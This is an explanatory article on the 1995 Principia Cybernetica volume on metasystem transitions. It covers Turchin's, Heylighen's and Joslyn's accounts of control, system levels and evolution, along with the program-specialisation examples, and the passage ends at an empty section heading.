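# The Quantum of Evolution: the 1995 Principia Cybernetica volume on metasystem transitions

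## The 1995 special issue, its authors and its central idea

*The Quantum of Evolution: Toward a Theory of Metasystem Transitions* is a collection of ten papers about how evolution produces new levels of organisation. Francis Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin edited it as a special issue of the journal *World Futures* (volume 45, numbers 1–4), published by Gordon and Breach in 1995. Its subject is the metasystem transition (MST), Turchin's term for the emergence of a new level of control, usually over several existing systems, which become subsystems of a larger whole. The subsystems and whatever controls them together form the metasystem. In their introduction to the volume on Principia Cybernetica's *Special Issue on "The Quantum of Evolution"* page, Heylighen and Joslyn count the origins of life, multicellular organisms and thought as large transitions of this kind. They call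 the transition a "quantum" because they see it as a discrete jump to a higher level of complexity.

The standard example is the multicellular organism, which Turchin and Joslyn describe in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*. A single cell can survive on its own. If it reproduces and the copies stay together, thousands or millions of them can eventually make up a new kind of organism. At first, control is little more than holding the cells together, which ordinary natural laws do without a separate controlling part. Later the cells specialise and form tissues, the tissues form organs, and hormones and nerves come to govern the whole. The controlling mechanism then affects both what the cells do and how many of them the organism produces. On this account the "jump" need not be sudden, because the nervous system arrived only after further transitions.

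### The basic terms

The contributors took most of their vocabulary from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations, and from the closely related field of systems theory.

Heylighen (2000), in *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View*, describes a *system* as a network of relations with a fairly stable identity. The material does not matter, since neurons, transistors, molecules or people could all carry the same organisation. Without this assumption, there would be little reason to expect that cells joining into a body and people joining into a society have anything informative in common.

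*Variety* is the number of distinct possible states. A traffic signal with three lamps, each on or off, has a variety of eight. A working British signal shows only four of these combinations (red, red with amber, green, amber). The rule that excludes the other four is a *constraint*, a reduction of variety.

Broadly, *control* means that one system restricts another's freedom, using a representation of that system. For example, a thermostat holds the air in a room near one of the many temperatures it could take, and it can do this because the state of its sensor represents the air's temperature. The contributors disagree about how much more than this is needed for something to count as control.

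The thermostat works by *feedback*, a loop in which the effects of an action influence the next action. The heater warms the air, the air changes the sensor, and the sensor switches the heater. Feedback is negative when the response opposes the change, as it does here. It is positive when the response adds to the change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Negative feedback interested these authors beyond its use in engineering because it offered a way to explain purpose. Scientists had long distrusted the idea of purpose, which they associated with a universe run by a supernatural being. In *The origins of purpose*, Powers (1995) argued that the discovery of negative-feedback control restored a natural, internal kind of purpose to science. A control system acts to keep something in a particular state, and its organisation is enough to explain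 why.

In a *hierarchy* of control, each controller has another above it. Turchin and Joslyn illustrate this with computers. In a mechanical calculator the top level is the execution of arithmetic operations. In John von Neumann's design, a stored program controls which operations the hardware carries out, which makes two levels. With Fortran, the first programming language independent of any particular machine, a translator reads what the user has written and produces the program, which makes three. (They leave out the human user, who is always at the top.)

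Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* explains that controllers pile up like this because the variety facing a single regulator can become too great for it, and further progress then requires a level above. But with each extra level, perceptions and commands have to travel further, and they pick up noise, errors and delays on the way. It is therefore better, where possible, to increase the capability of one layer than to add another. The same reasoning would explain why organisations flatten their hierarchies as their members become better educated and equipped.

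### Turchin's sequence of transitions

Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist who emigrated from the Soviet Union, introduced the metasystem transition in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), a cybernetic history of evolution from single-celled organisms to human culture. He expressed each transition as a short equation. If A is the activity at the top level of control in some system, a transition adds a new activity A′, which consists in controlling A:

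control of A = A′

Starting from the first organs of motion, Principia Cybernetica Web gives six steps:

- *Control of position is movement.* An animal with organs of motion can change where it is, while a plant stays where it took root.
- *Control of movement is irritability, or simple reflex.* A stimulus now determines when the animal moves. Turchin's example is the hydra, a tiny freshwater relative of the jellyfish, which squeezes itself into a ball when a needle pricks it.
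- *Control of irritability is complex reflex.* A net of nerve cells lies between the receptors and the muscles, and many signals together settle the response. Turchin called this the stage of the ant, whose behaviour can be elaborate but does not depend on what the individual ant has experienced.
- *Control of reflex is associating, or conditional reflex.* A dog can learn which response suits which situation, and keeps the successful pairing in memory.
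- *Control of associating is human thinking.* People can join ideas deliberately and imagine things they have never met, where the dog has to wait for experience to make the connection.
- *Control of human thinking is culture.* The language, customs and science that people share shape what each of them thinks.

The list is neat partly because the word "control" covers very different relations, such as a limb changing an animal's position and a language shaping a speaker's thoughts. The equation doesn't specify a mechanism, which Turchin and Joslyn regard as an advantage because it lets them identify a transition even where nobody knows the exact structure of the systems involved. But this also makes the equation easy to satisfy. It doesn't define what would count as failing to control the level below, so a reader who doubts that culture controls thinking, rather than merely influencing it,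 can't use the equation to settle the question.

Turchin and Joslyn proposed that metasystem transitions provide a kind of objective, quantitative measure of evolution that could distinguish progress from regress. For the measure to work, different observers would have to count the same transitions, so they would need a shared test for control.

The sequence also begins late. Turchin agreed that life starts with large molecules, not with animals, but said he knew too little molecular biology to trace the steps from those molecules to the cell. Two of the invited papers discuss this earlier stage.

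### The project behind the volume

The special issue came out of the Principia Cybernetica Project, which Turchin and Joslyn founded in 1989. Heylighen, of the Free University of Brussels, joined them in 1990, and the three formed the project's editorial board. They aimed to build a complete philosophy from cybernetic concepts, with a theory of what exists, a theory of knowledge and a system of values.

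In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory*, the three editors explain how the parts of their philosophy are meant to fit together. In their account, actions are the basic constituents of the world, and knowledge is a model that a person or group constructs and the environment then selects. The history of the universe since the Big Bang is a sequence of metasystem transitions. Extending that sequence gives a first glimpse of the future, and the dangers and opportunities it reveals call for an ethics. The philosophy therefore relies on the metasystem transition for much more than explaining the origin of multicellular life.

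The name alludes to *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell used mathematical methods to set out the foundations of mathematics. Heylighen thought cybernetics was in a similar position to mathematics before that work, with many successful applications but no theory to unite them. The project would apply cybernetics to itself. Kurt Gödel later proved that no formal system of the kind Whitehead and Russell wanted could be complete. Heylighen was aware of this objection and answered that a working framework does not need formal completeness, and that a cybernetic *Principia* should stay open-ended, with room for different degrees of precision. Charles François, another contributor to the 1995 volume, took a similar view of the field in *Systemics and Cybernetics in a Historical Perspective* (1999), describing its concepts as "still now evolving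 and far from being stabilized".

The editors worked largely online, which was unusual at the time. They opened an electronic discussion list in 1991 and a website in 1993, which held about 2,000 linked documents by 2000. They also met in person, and Heylighen's *Workbook of the 1st Principia Cybernetica Workshop* (1991) collects abstracts and short papers from a meeting in Brussels. The special issue was one stage of this work. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bibliography on Principia Cybernetica* mentions a longer-term plan for a monograph in which the editorial board would synthesise the ideas its members had developed separately. In *Francis Heylighen*, the biography on his university page, Heylighen describes the project as now "essentially dormant" after Turchin's death.

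### The ten papers

The editors' more limited purpose for the volume itself was to start a dialogue among other researchers who had developed schemes of evolutionary levels in parallel with Turchin. They named William Powers and the psychologist Donald Campbell. Powers had proposed in 1973 that behaviour depends on a hierarchy of control systems, in which the higher ones set targets for the lower ones. Campbell had described in 1974 a nested hierarchy of *vicarious selectors*, mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. Vision, for example, lets an animal see a cliff edge and turn back, so it rejects a fatal move without dying. The editors thought that schemes like these analysed the levels but did not focus on how a new level comes into being, which was central to Turchin's theory.

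Some of the invited authors came from well outside evolutionary biology. Elan Moritz worked on memes, which *Memetic Science* (Moritz, 1990) defines as units of cultural transfer, such as ideas, tunes and fashions, that people copy with some degree of fidelity. *Metasystem transition schemes in computer science and mathematics* (Glück and Klimov, 1995) discusses metacomputation, in which programs analyze, transform or run other programs.

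| Pages | Paper | Authors and background | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | *Towards a Theory of Metasystem Transitions* | Francis Heylighen (cybernetician, Free University of Brussels) and Cliff Joslyn (American systems scientist) | The editors' introduction |
| 5–57 | *A Dialogue on Metasystem Transition* | Valentin Turchin (physicist and computer scientist) | The theory and its philosophical assumptions, in conversation with an imaginary sceptic |
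| 59–85 | *(Meta)systems as Constraints on Variation* | Heylighen | A classification of metasystems and related wholes, with a history of the main transitions |
| 87–123 | *Semantic Control Systems* | Joslyn | The concepts of system and control, and the part that meaning plays in control |
| 125–138 | *The Origins of Purpose* | Powers (American control theorist, originator of perceptual control theory) | A feedback-based scenario for the origin of life |
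| from 139 | *Origin of Life as the First MST* | Jon Umerez and Alvaro Moreno (philosophers of biology, University of the Basque Country) | Parallel ideas in theoretical biology, and how levels relate to each other |
| 155–171 | *Metasystems, Memes and Cybernetic Immortality* | Elan Moritz (Institute for Memetic Research, Florida) | Memes and the possible evolution of immortal "beings" |
| from 173 | *An Integrative View of Meta System Transition* | Charles François (Argentine Association for General Systems Theory and Cybernetics) | Concepts from outside the theory that might clarify it, with human society as a possible application |
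| 181–212 | *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* | Heylighen and Donald Campbell (American psychologist) | Cooperation, competition and the evolution of social control |
| 213–243 | *Metasystem Transition Schemes in Computer Science and Mathematics* | Glück and Klimov (computer scientists) | Uses of the theory in programming and mathematics |

The project's online contents list gives page 181 as the start of both Moritz's paper and the one by Heylighen and Campbell. Page 181 is correct for the second, which Heylighen lists at 181–212 in *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*. Turchin cites Moritz's paper at 155–171, which fits the gap before François's paper. The contents list also puts François's paper before Moritz's, but by page number Moritz's comes first.

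The editors wrote or co-wrote five of the ten papers, and these five fill about 150 of the volume's roughly 240 pages, so the dialogue they hoped for was somewhat lopsided. Campbell co-wrote a paper on social organisation with Heylighen, and Powers wrote one alone.

Editors Heylighen and Joslyn admitted that there was "as yet no consensus on many of these topics", and offered the collection as an overview of the main issues and approaches. They also pointed out that Heylighen's definition of a metasystem transition differs in some respects from Turchin's. Powers began by telling readers that his concept of control was "different from, but perhaps not inconsistent with" those of Joslyn, Turchin and Heylighen.

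## What counts as a metasystem transition

Turchin and Heylighen differed over what turns a group of systems into a metasystem. Turchin's definition requires a controller, while Heylighen's requires a particular pattern of constraint and so includes some cases where a controller is hard to identify.

### Turchin's definition

In his dialogue with the imaginary sceptic, Turchin began with the definition from his 1977 book. Take a system S, and suppose there is some way of making copies of it, possibly with variations. The copies unite into a new system, S′, which also contains a mechanism that controls how they behave and how more of them come into being. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S, and its creation is a metasystem transition. He wrote this as

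S → S′ = C * (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

where C is the controller and S₁ to Sₙ are the copies. The symbols are not arithmetic. The plus signs collect the copies, and the asterisk means that C controls them. Turchin's shorter equation, control of A = A′, names only activities, while this one also has a place for the number of systems under control. He said that a new level of control "usually" comes with such a union of systems, so he left room for a controller that governs only one.

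The prefix "meta-" came from the mathematician David Hilbert, who used "metamathematics" for the mathematical theory of proof. Metamathematicians study the proofs that mathematicians write, and use formal rules to check or even generate them.

Turchin described the size of a transition by its *scope* and its *scale of integration*. Scope is the kind of system the transition starts from, such as an atom when a hydrogen molecule forms or a human being when a society forms. Scale of integration is the number of systems united, n, which is 2 for the hydrogen molecule and about 6 × 10²³ for a gram-atom of a crystallising substance. Neither measures how strong the control is. Turchin acknowledged that a controlling agent could be so weak as to be "practically nonexistent", but he left strength out of his diagrams.

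The sceptic in the dialogue complains that there is something mystical about how the controller, C, appears. Turchin answers that no general mechanism exists, because how it appears depends on the physical nature of the system, and gives two examples. Two or three atoms do not make a crystal even in the right positions, but above some minimum number the arrangement becomes stable and grows. In animal and human groups, a small advantage can grow. An animal that is slightly stronger than the others takes more food and becomes stronger still, and the first person in a group to own a gun can stop the rest from getting one. These cases have little in common, since the dominant animal is one of the original systems, whereas the crystal has no separate controller and C has to stand for a property of the whole.

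### Why evolution would build in levels

Turchin thought larger wholes have two advantages. They are harder to break up, because the energy that binds a structure grows with its volume, while outside disturbances act on its surface. They also contain more units, which allows more trials and gives a better chance of finding something useful.

The number of possible arrangements grows far faster than the number of units. Five units in a row have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, which are easy to try. A hundred units have about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷. (An online copy of the dialogue appears to give 10⁵⁶, which is much too small, but the correct figure strengthens the argument.) Turchin argued that even if billions of billions of these orders were useful, blind search would have almost no chance of finding one in ten billion years. He proposed that trial and error works on a few units at a time,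 and that each stable arrangement it finds becomes a single unit in the next round.

A made-up example shows how much building in levels can shorten a search. If 125 units are combined five at a time, they make 25 blocks, which make 5 larger blocks, which make the whole. That is 31 assemblies, each with 120 possible orders, so the search needs at most 31 × 120 = 3,720 trials. Searching all the orders of 125 units at once could take about 1.9 × 10²⁰⁹ trials.

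The saving depends on being able to test each block alone. A block of five has to be stable before the other 120 units are in place and remain a good choice after they arrive. The example also assumes that the units already fall into the right groups. Proteins don't fit these assumptions well, because amino acids that are far apart in the chain can end up touching in the folded molecule, and then the value of one depends on the other. With the groups fixed, building in levels can reach only about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of the 10²⁰⁹ orders, so it will miss the best order if that order doesn't divide neatly into blocks.

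Herbert Simon, whose theory Heylighen wanted to combine with Turchin's, had made a similar argument in 1962 with a story about two watchmakers. One assembles each watch in a single run, and it falls apart whenever a customer interrupts. The other builds small stable subassemblies and loses only the one he is working on. Simon's subassemblies and the blocks in Turchin's argument need to be stable, but they don't need a controller. Turchin's argument therefore gives a reason to expect nested parts, but he needed something more to explain why new levels of control should appear.

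### Branching growth

What counts as a metasystem transition depends partly on what a controller makes possible. Turchin's law of the branching growth of the penultimate level is that the systems just below a new controller multiply once the controller exists. Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* adds that they diversify, because a greater variety of subsystems becomes useful only when something can coordinate them. That variety makes improving the controller more worthwhile, which makes still more variety useful.

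Turchin's genetic example is the coding of proteins by sequences of four kinds of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Once this code existed, the sequences grew into molecules many thousands of nucleotides long. Once cells could cooperate, organisms grew from small groups of cells to the size of present-day animals. In another of his examples, an animal might gain a few extra light receptors. These are of limited use until a new level of control compresses their signals and turns them into action. After that, the number of receptors grows rapidly.

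Turchin's mathematical example is the invention of proof. The Egyptians calculated the area of a circle of radius r as (8/9 × 2r)², which takes π as about 3.16, but they had no proof of the formula. For Turchin, the Greeks added a new level when they began to require proofs, because a proof is an activity directed at formulas. The number of formulas then grew rapidly. By his account, the mathematics of the ancient East had made almost no progress for up to two thousand years, and the Greeks produced the whole of school geometry in one or two centuries. Algebra changed arithmetic in a similar way. Equations, which had served as instructions for calculating, became objects with their own rules, and people wrote many more of them.

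Turchin called these "instances of a general cybernetic law", but he did not count cases or look for controllers that had failed to produce growth. His own example of the hydrogen molecule does not grow beyond two atoms. He did say that the growth happens "typically", which makes the law hard to refute with a single exception. The Greek case is also difficult because Turchin thought proof came out of the habit of public dispute in Greek democracy, and that habit might have led to more mathematics in other ways too.

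### Heylighen's classification

Heylighen's paper, *(Meta)systems as Constraints on Variation*, begins with a more abstract idea of a system. Heylighen and Joslyn (1992), in *System2*, define a system as a constraint on variety. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) use berries to explain how a constraint lets an observer make predictions. Suppose berries could be small or large and green or red, but only small green and large red ones occur. Anyone who knows a berry's size can then predict its colour.

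*System2* also describes a constructivist view, in which the observer creates the constraint by choosing what to exclude, and so draws the boundary of the system. This view is hard to reconcile with Turchin's hope for an objective measure of evolution, since two observers might draw the boundaries differently.

Heylighen sorted "higher-order" systems along the dimensions of constraint, variety and variation. Each dimension has two values, which makes eight combinations. Variety means differences that exist side by side, while variation means change from one state to another over time. He defined a metasystem as a constrained variation of constrained variety.

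A traffic signal can illustrate the phrase, although the example is not Heylighen's. The rule about which lamps can light together is a constraint, so the signal is a system. If the signal has several such rules, for example one for the day and another for the night, the rule itself can vary. If a clock determines when each rule applies, this variation is constrained too, and the signal with its clock is a metasystem.

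The scheme contains two classes of metasystem. A metasystem needs both constraint and variation, so the two classes would differ in variety, with many subsystems side by side in one and a single subsystem in the other. A *supersystem* also joins several systems under a constraint, but it lacks the constrained variation. On this reading, a clump of identical cells would be a supersystem. It would become a metasystem when something in the whole determined which cells turned into skin and which into nerve. Accordingly, Heylighen's list of important transitions includes "multicellular differentiation", not just multicellularity. By contrast, the biologist Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, regarded differentiation as a typical but not a necessary result of control.

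Heylighen's full list is mechanical motion, dissipative structuration (patterns that last only while energy flows through them), life, multicellular differentiation, sexuality, simple reflex, complex reflex, associating, thinking, metarationality and social interaction. The list starts well before Turchin's sequence of animal behaviour, and its most unusual entry is sexuality.

In *Sexuality as a Metasystem Transition*, Heylighen (1994) explains that DNA can change in many ways and that most mutations are harmful. Sexual reproduction constrains this change by combining a DNA sequence only with another from an organism of the same type. Both sequences have already worked in the parents, so the combination will probably work too. The offspring also vary more, so natural selection is less likely to eliminate them all, and one is more likely to be fitter than its parents. As evidence that recombination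 is an effective way to search, Heylighen cites genetic algorithms, which are computer programs that solve problems by recombining candidate solutions.

The metasystem that emerges is the species, which he defines as all the organisms that can recombine their genes in this way. In his view, no individual in a sexual species really reproduces, since its offspring always differ from it genetically. Only the species does, by maintaining a fairly stable gene pool.

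This case fits Heylighen's definition much better than Turchin's formula. The limits on who can mate with whom do constrain how DNA varies, but no part of a species does the controlling, so nothing obvious corresponds to C. The case fits poorly even with Heylighen's own description of control as a constraint that a separate system exerts. The biological argument is also incomplete, because the advantages of variety would have to outweigh a disadvantage of sexual reproduction. A female that reproduces without males can have up to twice as many daughters, as the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had made well known in the 1970s.

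### Discrete jumps or faster change

In his paper, Heylighen interprets transitions as phases of accelerated change in a continuous progression towards greater variety, not as the discrete steps that "quantum" in the volume's title implies. Change accelerates because of the loop behind branching growth, in which more control makes more variety useful and more variety makes more control useful. It slows again as the system approaches a new equilibrium.

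A small model, which is not Heylighen's, makes the difference clearer. Let V be the variety of the subsystems and C the capacity to control them, and let each grow in proportion to the other:

dV/dt = aC, dC/dt = bV

Here a and b are positive constants. Both quantities eventually grow exponentially, at the rate √(ab), until something outside the equations, such as a shortage of food, slows them down. The result is a smooth S-shaped curve with no jump, though its steep part would look like a step a billion years later. Anyone counting such transitions would have to decide how steep the curve must be.

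The two views are compatible if the structure is discrete and its growth is continuous. An animal either has a nerve net or does not, even if the net took a long time to spread and improve. But intermediate forms make it difficult to decide even whether the structure is present, particularly if very weak controllers count.

Jagers op Akkerhuis (2025) proposes a stricter test, "dual closure", in *There Is No Common Basis for Integrating Analyses of Hierarchy in Nature*. A bacterium passes because it has a closed network of chemical reactions and a closed membrane, and each depends on the other. The reactions produce molecules for the membrane, and the membrane stops the reacting molecules from drifting away. Because a loop is either closed or open, the test gives a yes-or-no answer at each level from subatomic particles to animals with nervous systems. But it excludes societies and ecosystems,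 which count only as systems of interacting parts.

### Programs that work on programs

In computing it is much easier to tell when a new level exists, because a program either takes another program as its input or it doesn't. This makes Glück and Klimov's paper the most exact application of the theory in the volume. Their subject, metacomputation, includes *specialisation*, in which a program called a specialiser takes another program and part of its input, and produces a faster program that needs only the remaining input. For example, a program that raises x to the power n has to count its multiplications. Specialised to n = 3, it becomes x × x × x.

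*Supercompilation*, Turchin's own method, goes further. A supercompiler traces a program's execution while some of the input is still unknown. Where the next step depends on an unknown value, it follows each possibility. When it reaches a state similar to an earlier one, it links back to that earlier state. It then generates a new program from the resulting map, leaving out the unnecessary steps.

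Compiling is a good example of how the levels work. An interpreter, int, reads a program p and its data d, and carries out p's instructions one at a time. A compiler translates p once, into a program t that runs without the interpreter. In the usual notation, with spec for the specialiser:

spec(int, p) = t, where t(d) = int(p, d)

The specialiser has fixed one of the interpreter's two inputs, the program, and what remains is a compiled version of p. Since the specialiser is itself a program, it can also work on a copy of itself:

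spec(spec, int) = compiler

spec(spec, spec) = compiler generator

The compiler turns any program p into its compiled form. The compiler generator turns any interpreter into a compiler, so anyone who has the generator can make a compiler for a new programming language by writing only an interpreter. These three equations are called the Futamura projections, after the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura. Klimov (2022), in *Why...not widely used in practice?*, calls the third a large-scale metasystem transition.

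If a metasystem transition turns a member of some class into another member of the same class, it can happen repeatedly. Turchin called the system that contains all the resulting levels an *ultrametasystem*. His example was people making tools to make better tools. Programs that transform programs also fit the description very well. According to Wikipedia, hierarchies of such programs can have any number of levels, and this line of research dates to Turchin's Refal system in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

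The compiler generator shows a kind of branching growth, since a single one can produce compilers for many languages. But a programmer chooses and builds the levels. The equations don't depend on random variation or natural selection, so their success is not evidence that cells or nervous systems arose in the same way. The methods also spread slowly, as Klimov acknowledged in the title of a talk 27 years after the paper.

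### Major transitions and later use

In the same year as the special issue, Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which also divides the history of life into a few large steps. Each step is a change in how living things store and pass on information. In many of them, units that once reproduced independently can afterwards reproduce only as part of a larger whole. Their central problem is conflict, because natural selection favours a cell that multiplies at the expense of the body, and they had to explain why such cells don't usually destroy it.

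| Step | Turchin | Heylighen | Maynard Smith and Szathmáry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells, formed when simpler ones merged | Not in his sequence | Not on his list | Yes |
| Sexual reproduction | Not in his sequence | Yes | Yes |
| Multicellular organisms | Yes | Yes, as differentiation | Yes |
| Reflexes and learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insect colonies | No | Not on his list | Yes |
| Human society | Yes, as culture | Yes, as social interaction | Yes, with language |

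The disagreements follow from the criteria. A dog that learns has a new kind of control over its reflexes, but no independent creatures merged to produce it. Worker ants have mostly stopped reproducing for themselves, which makes the colony a major transition. Turchin granted that one could call an anthill a single organism, but he saw it as an "evolutionary blind alley" because the ants create no new models of reality.

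Complex cells are harder to fit to Turchin's definition, which starts from copies of one system, because their ancestors were different kinds of cell, one of which came to live inside another. Sharov therefore added symbiosis as a second, "heterogeneous" route to a metasystem. He also wrote that either route succeeds only if cooperation between the components is evolutionarily stable. This brings the theory close to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's problem, which is missing from Turchin's formula because the formula starts with C already in control.

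Biologists mostly adopted the language of major transitions, while the concept of the metasystem transition remained in use mainly among the people who had developed it. Turchin's *Metacomputation* (1996), written for a seminar on partial evaluation (program specialisation), combined it with supercompilation, and Klimov was still using it in 2022. CLEA, Heylighen's research centre in Brussels, uses the term for the emergence of any new level during evolution, starting from quantum fluctuations. This usage is broader than either 1995 definition because it includes neither a controller nor a constraint.

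Outside the volume, *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015) applies the idea to human history and identifies three new levels of organisation there. It cites Heylighen's 1995 work and treats "metasystem" and "major transition" as synonyms, although the two theories differ on ants and reflexes. Jagers op Akkerhuis also cites Heylighen, but for his 1989 and 1990 work on closure, and sees no sign that researchers will soon agree on what a level is.

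## What counts as control, from molecules to organisms

If a metasystem transition is the arrival of a new controller, how often it happens depends on what counts as control. Turchin used the word broadly enough to include two hydrogen atoms joining into a molecule. Joslyn and Powers used narrower senses, in which control does not appear in nature before life.

### Turchin's scheme

Turchin built his definition from actions, which he took to be more basic than objects. An *agent* is whatever performs an organised set of actions. It has freedom when it can take more than one action, and one agent causes something in another by restricting the other's freedom. The sceptic in his dialogue objects that an action can also increase freedom, as when someone frees a prisoner from jail. Turchin answers that the liberator has restricted the locks and the jailers.

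Control adds a loop between a controlled system, S, and a controller, which contains an agent, A′, and a representation of S, R′. A′ restricts what S can do. The behaviour of S changes R′, and the state of R′ then limits what A′ does next. A′ can affect S to any degree, even by destroying it, while S can affect A′ only through R′. A computer executing the instruction "if x < y" is a simple example. It can change x and y in any way, but at that moment they affect it only through a single true-or-false value.

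Turchin called keeping a variable near a target "regulation" and treated it as a special case of control. In regulation, the controller has a part that represents the goal, and the controller lowers the variable when it is too high and raises it when it is too low. Many cyberneticians used "control" to mean only regulation. Turchin wanted a wider concept because some of his main examples, such as metamathematics, don't involve keeping a variable near a target.

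He also wanted control to be a basic feature of the world, so that evolution by metasystem transitions would be equally basic. His broadest concept of control doesn't even require a representation. Cosmic rays cause mutations, and he counted this as a blind kind of control over genes. By his own definitions it is only causation, since the rays restrict the genes but there is no feedback from the genes to the rays.

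### The hydrogen molecule

In a hydrogen molecule, an electron shell holds two protons at a certain distance from each other. Turchin treated the protons as the controlled system, the shell as the controller and the distance x as the representation. Nothing happens while the protons rest at their equilibrium distance x₀. Then something pushes one of them and gives it momentum p. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Harmonic Oscillator as a Control System*, which Turchin wrote in 1996, labels the steps that follow:

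dx/dt = p/m (perception)

F = −k(x − x₀) (information)

dp/dt = F (action)

Here m is a mass and k is the stiffness of the bond. The momentum changes the distance, the changed distance produces a force in the opposite direction, and the force changes the momentum.

These are the equations of any frictionless spring. If the push supplies a momentum p₀, their solution is

x = x₀ + (p₀/√(km)) sin(√(k/m) t)

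The distance oscillates around x₀ forever. Each time the protons pass x₀, they move as fast as they did at the start, so the shell keeps reversing the disturbance but never reduces it. Turchin acknowledged two other gaps. The shell has no representation of its own, because the distance is a feature of the protons. No part of the molecule stores the goal either, although the molecule behaves as if it had one.

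Almost any stable arrangement, including a pendulum, a bridge and an atom in a crystal, obeys the same equations if the disturbance is small enough. This concept of control excludes two free atoms drifting apart, for example, but it doesn't separate organisms from other things that hold together. That breadth suited Turchin, who wanted to find metasystem transitions even in basic physics. But with so broad a concept, "a new level of control has emerged" can mean little more than "a stable whole has formed".

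### Joslyn's definition of a system

Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, tried to clarify the concept of control before anyone used it to define a metasystem transition. He left out how control systems arise and combine, and wrote that readers should take his results as prior to any statement of the transition principle. His method, which he called "semiformal", mixes mathematical definitions with ones in ordinary language and lets later definitions revise earlier ones, even at the risk of circularity. The editors already knew how hard it was to agree on definitions. Joslyn, Heylighen and Bollen (1992), in *Systems Concepts*, explain that when the editors drew up a list of basic concepts in 1992, they gave rival definitions separate entries. Even "distinction" has one entry by Heylighen and Joslyn and another by Turchin.

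To define a system formally, Joslyn lists the states that each part could have. X is the set of all combinations of those states. A system S is any non-empty subset of X, and its constraint is what remains, X − S. In his example one part can be in state a, b or c and the other in state α or β, which makes six conceivable combinations:

S = {(a, α), (a, β), (b, α)}

X − S = {(b, β), (c, α), (c, β)}

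The system allows three combinations of states and excludes three. If the first part is in state a, the second can be in either of its states. If the first part is in state b, the second has to be in state α. The first part is never in state c.

Joslyn measured variety in two ways. *Dimensional variety* is the number of parts or properties, which is two here. *Cardinal variety* is the number of allowed combinations, which is three. A box of sand has a great deal of both but no constraint, because the grains can lie in any arrangement. Joslyn therefore called it an aggregate instead of a proper system.

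An animal that evolves a new sense gains a dimension, while one that keeps its temperature steady reduces the cardinal variety along a dimension it already has. Joslyn thought these changes were fundamentally different because nobody has a list of all possible dimensions from which to exclude some. For example, knowing that something is not a shoe doesn't help us work out what it is. He used this difference to reconcile the view that observers create systems with the view that systems exist independently of them. Observers have to introduce the dimensions, but they can then ask which combinations occur.

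### Passive and active control

Joslyn distinguished two meanings of control, which he labelled control₁ and control₂. He described one as passive and the other as active.

Passive control exists whenever the actions of one system restrict the freedom of another, which is a definition that Turchin had offered in 1992. A damped spring qualifies:

m d²x/dt² = −k₁x − k₂ dx/dt

The k₁ term pulls the spring back, and the k₂ term, friction, eventually brings it to rest. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley behaves in much the same way. Joslyn thought counting such systems as control was too broad for control theory, since every stable form in the universe would then be the result of control.

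In active control, a quantity stays the same even though the conditions that would normally determine it have changed. A ball in a valley would be under active control if it stayed at one spot on the valley's side while the valley changed shape. Joslyn adapted this definition from Richard Marken, a psychologist who worked on Powers's theory and had defined a controlled variable as one that remains stable despite factors that should make it vary.

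Joslyn tried to exclude trivial kinds of stability from the definition of control. A ball that nothing can reach doesn't qualify, because the environment has to act on a controlled system. A ball bolted to a pedestal doesn't qualify either, because the ball and pedestal form a new object with no freedom to lose. A deep cellar is harder to exclude, because it seems to fit the wording of the definition even though nothing in it actively regulates its temperature. The weather affects the cellar, but its temperature hardly changes between summer and winter because the surrounding earth warms and cools so slowly.

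Joslyn argued that a system under active control must contain a regulator, whose changes cancel those of the environment. The controlled variable is then in *dynamic equilibrium*: it stays constant only because something else keeps changing. The cellar has no regulator, so he either needed the regulator as an extra condition or left a gap in the derivation. He showed that dynamic equilibrium alone is not enough for control. For example, water can boil at a steady rate, but it boils faster when someone turns up the heat.

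A regulator can respond to a disturbance or to its result. A heating system with an outdoor sensor could in principle cancel the effect of cold weather exactly, but it would also have to allow for every open window, and its errors could build up. A system with an indoor sensor always leaves some error because it reacts only after the room's temperature has changed, but it can then measure and correct that error. Joslyn's conclusion that real organisms rely on feedback is too strong, since cold skin can start a person shivering before the inside of the body has cooled, but the shivering would be hard to adjust without feedback.

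### Why control would need meaning

A feedback loop works only if it responds in the right direction. Joslyn imagined a simple organism that lives in the sea between warm water above and cold water below. It can be too hot, too cold or just right, and it can go up, go down or do nothing. There are 3³ = 27 rules for pairing its conditions with its actions, and only three keep its temperature under control. Under all three, the organism goes down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold. They differ only in what it does when the temperature is right. Narrowing 27 rules to three takes log₂(27/3), or about 3.17, bits of information. Joslyn wrote that all the other rules produce positive feedback, which isn't quite true, because an organism that never moves has no feedback.

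Natural selection has to set the rule for the organism, as an engineer does for a thermostat, because no law of nature determines it. Joslyn compared the link between "too hot" and "go down" to the link between a word and its object, which could also have been different. He therefore called the first link a *semantic relation*, and said that for this organism "too hot" means "go down". He did not mean that the organism is conscious, or even that it learns.

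A finished thermostat, however, follows physical law as strictly as a spring does. Joslyn answered that an engineer can compare the thermostat's wiring with other possible wirings, though the thermostat itself has only one. But then whether meaning is present depends on which alternatives the engineer considers, and engineers choose springs too. A better reason for separating the two is that swapping two wires can make a thermostat heat a room that is already hot, whereas no ordinary spring pushes away from its resting point.

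Joslyn then proposed that active control is necessary and sufficient for "the presence of life". He meant that any control system must have been made by a living thing, not that thermostats are alive. He did not try to prove this claim, which depends on nobody having found a control system that life didn't produce.

He also asked which kind of control a metasystem transition requires, and favoured active control as the richer basis for a hierarchy. That choice would exclude self-organising chemical reactions and Turchin's hydrogen molecule.

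### Powers on the origin of life

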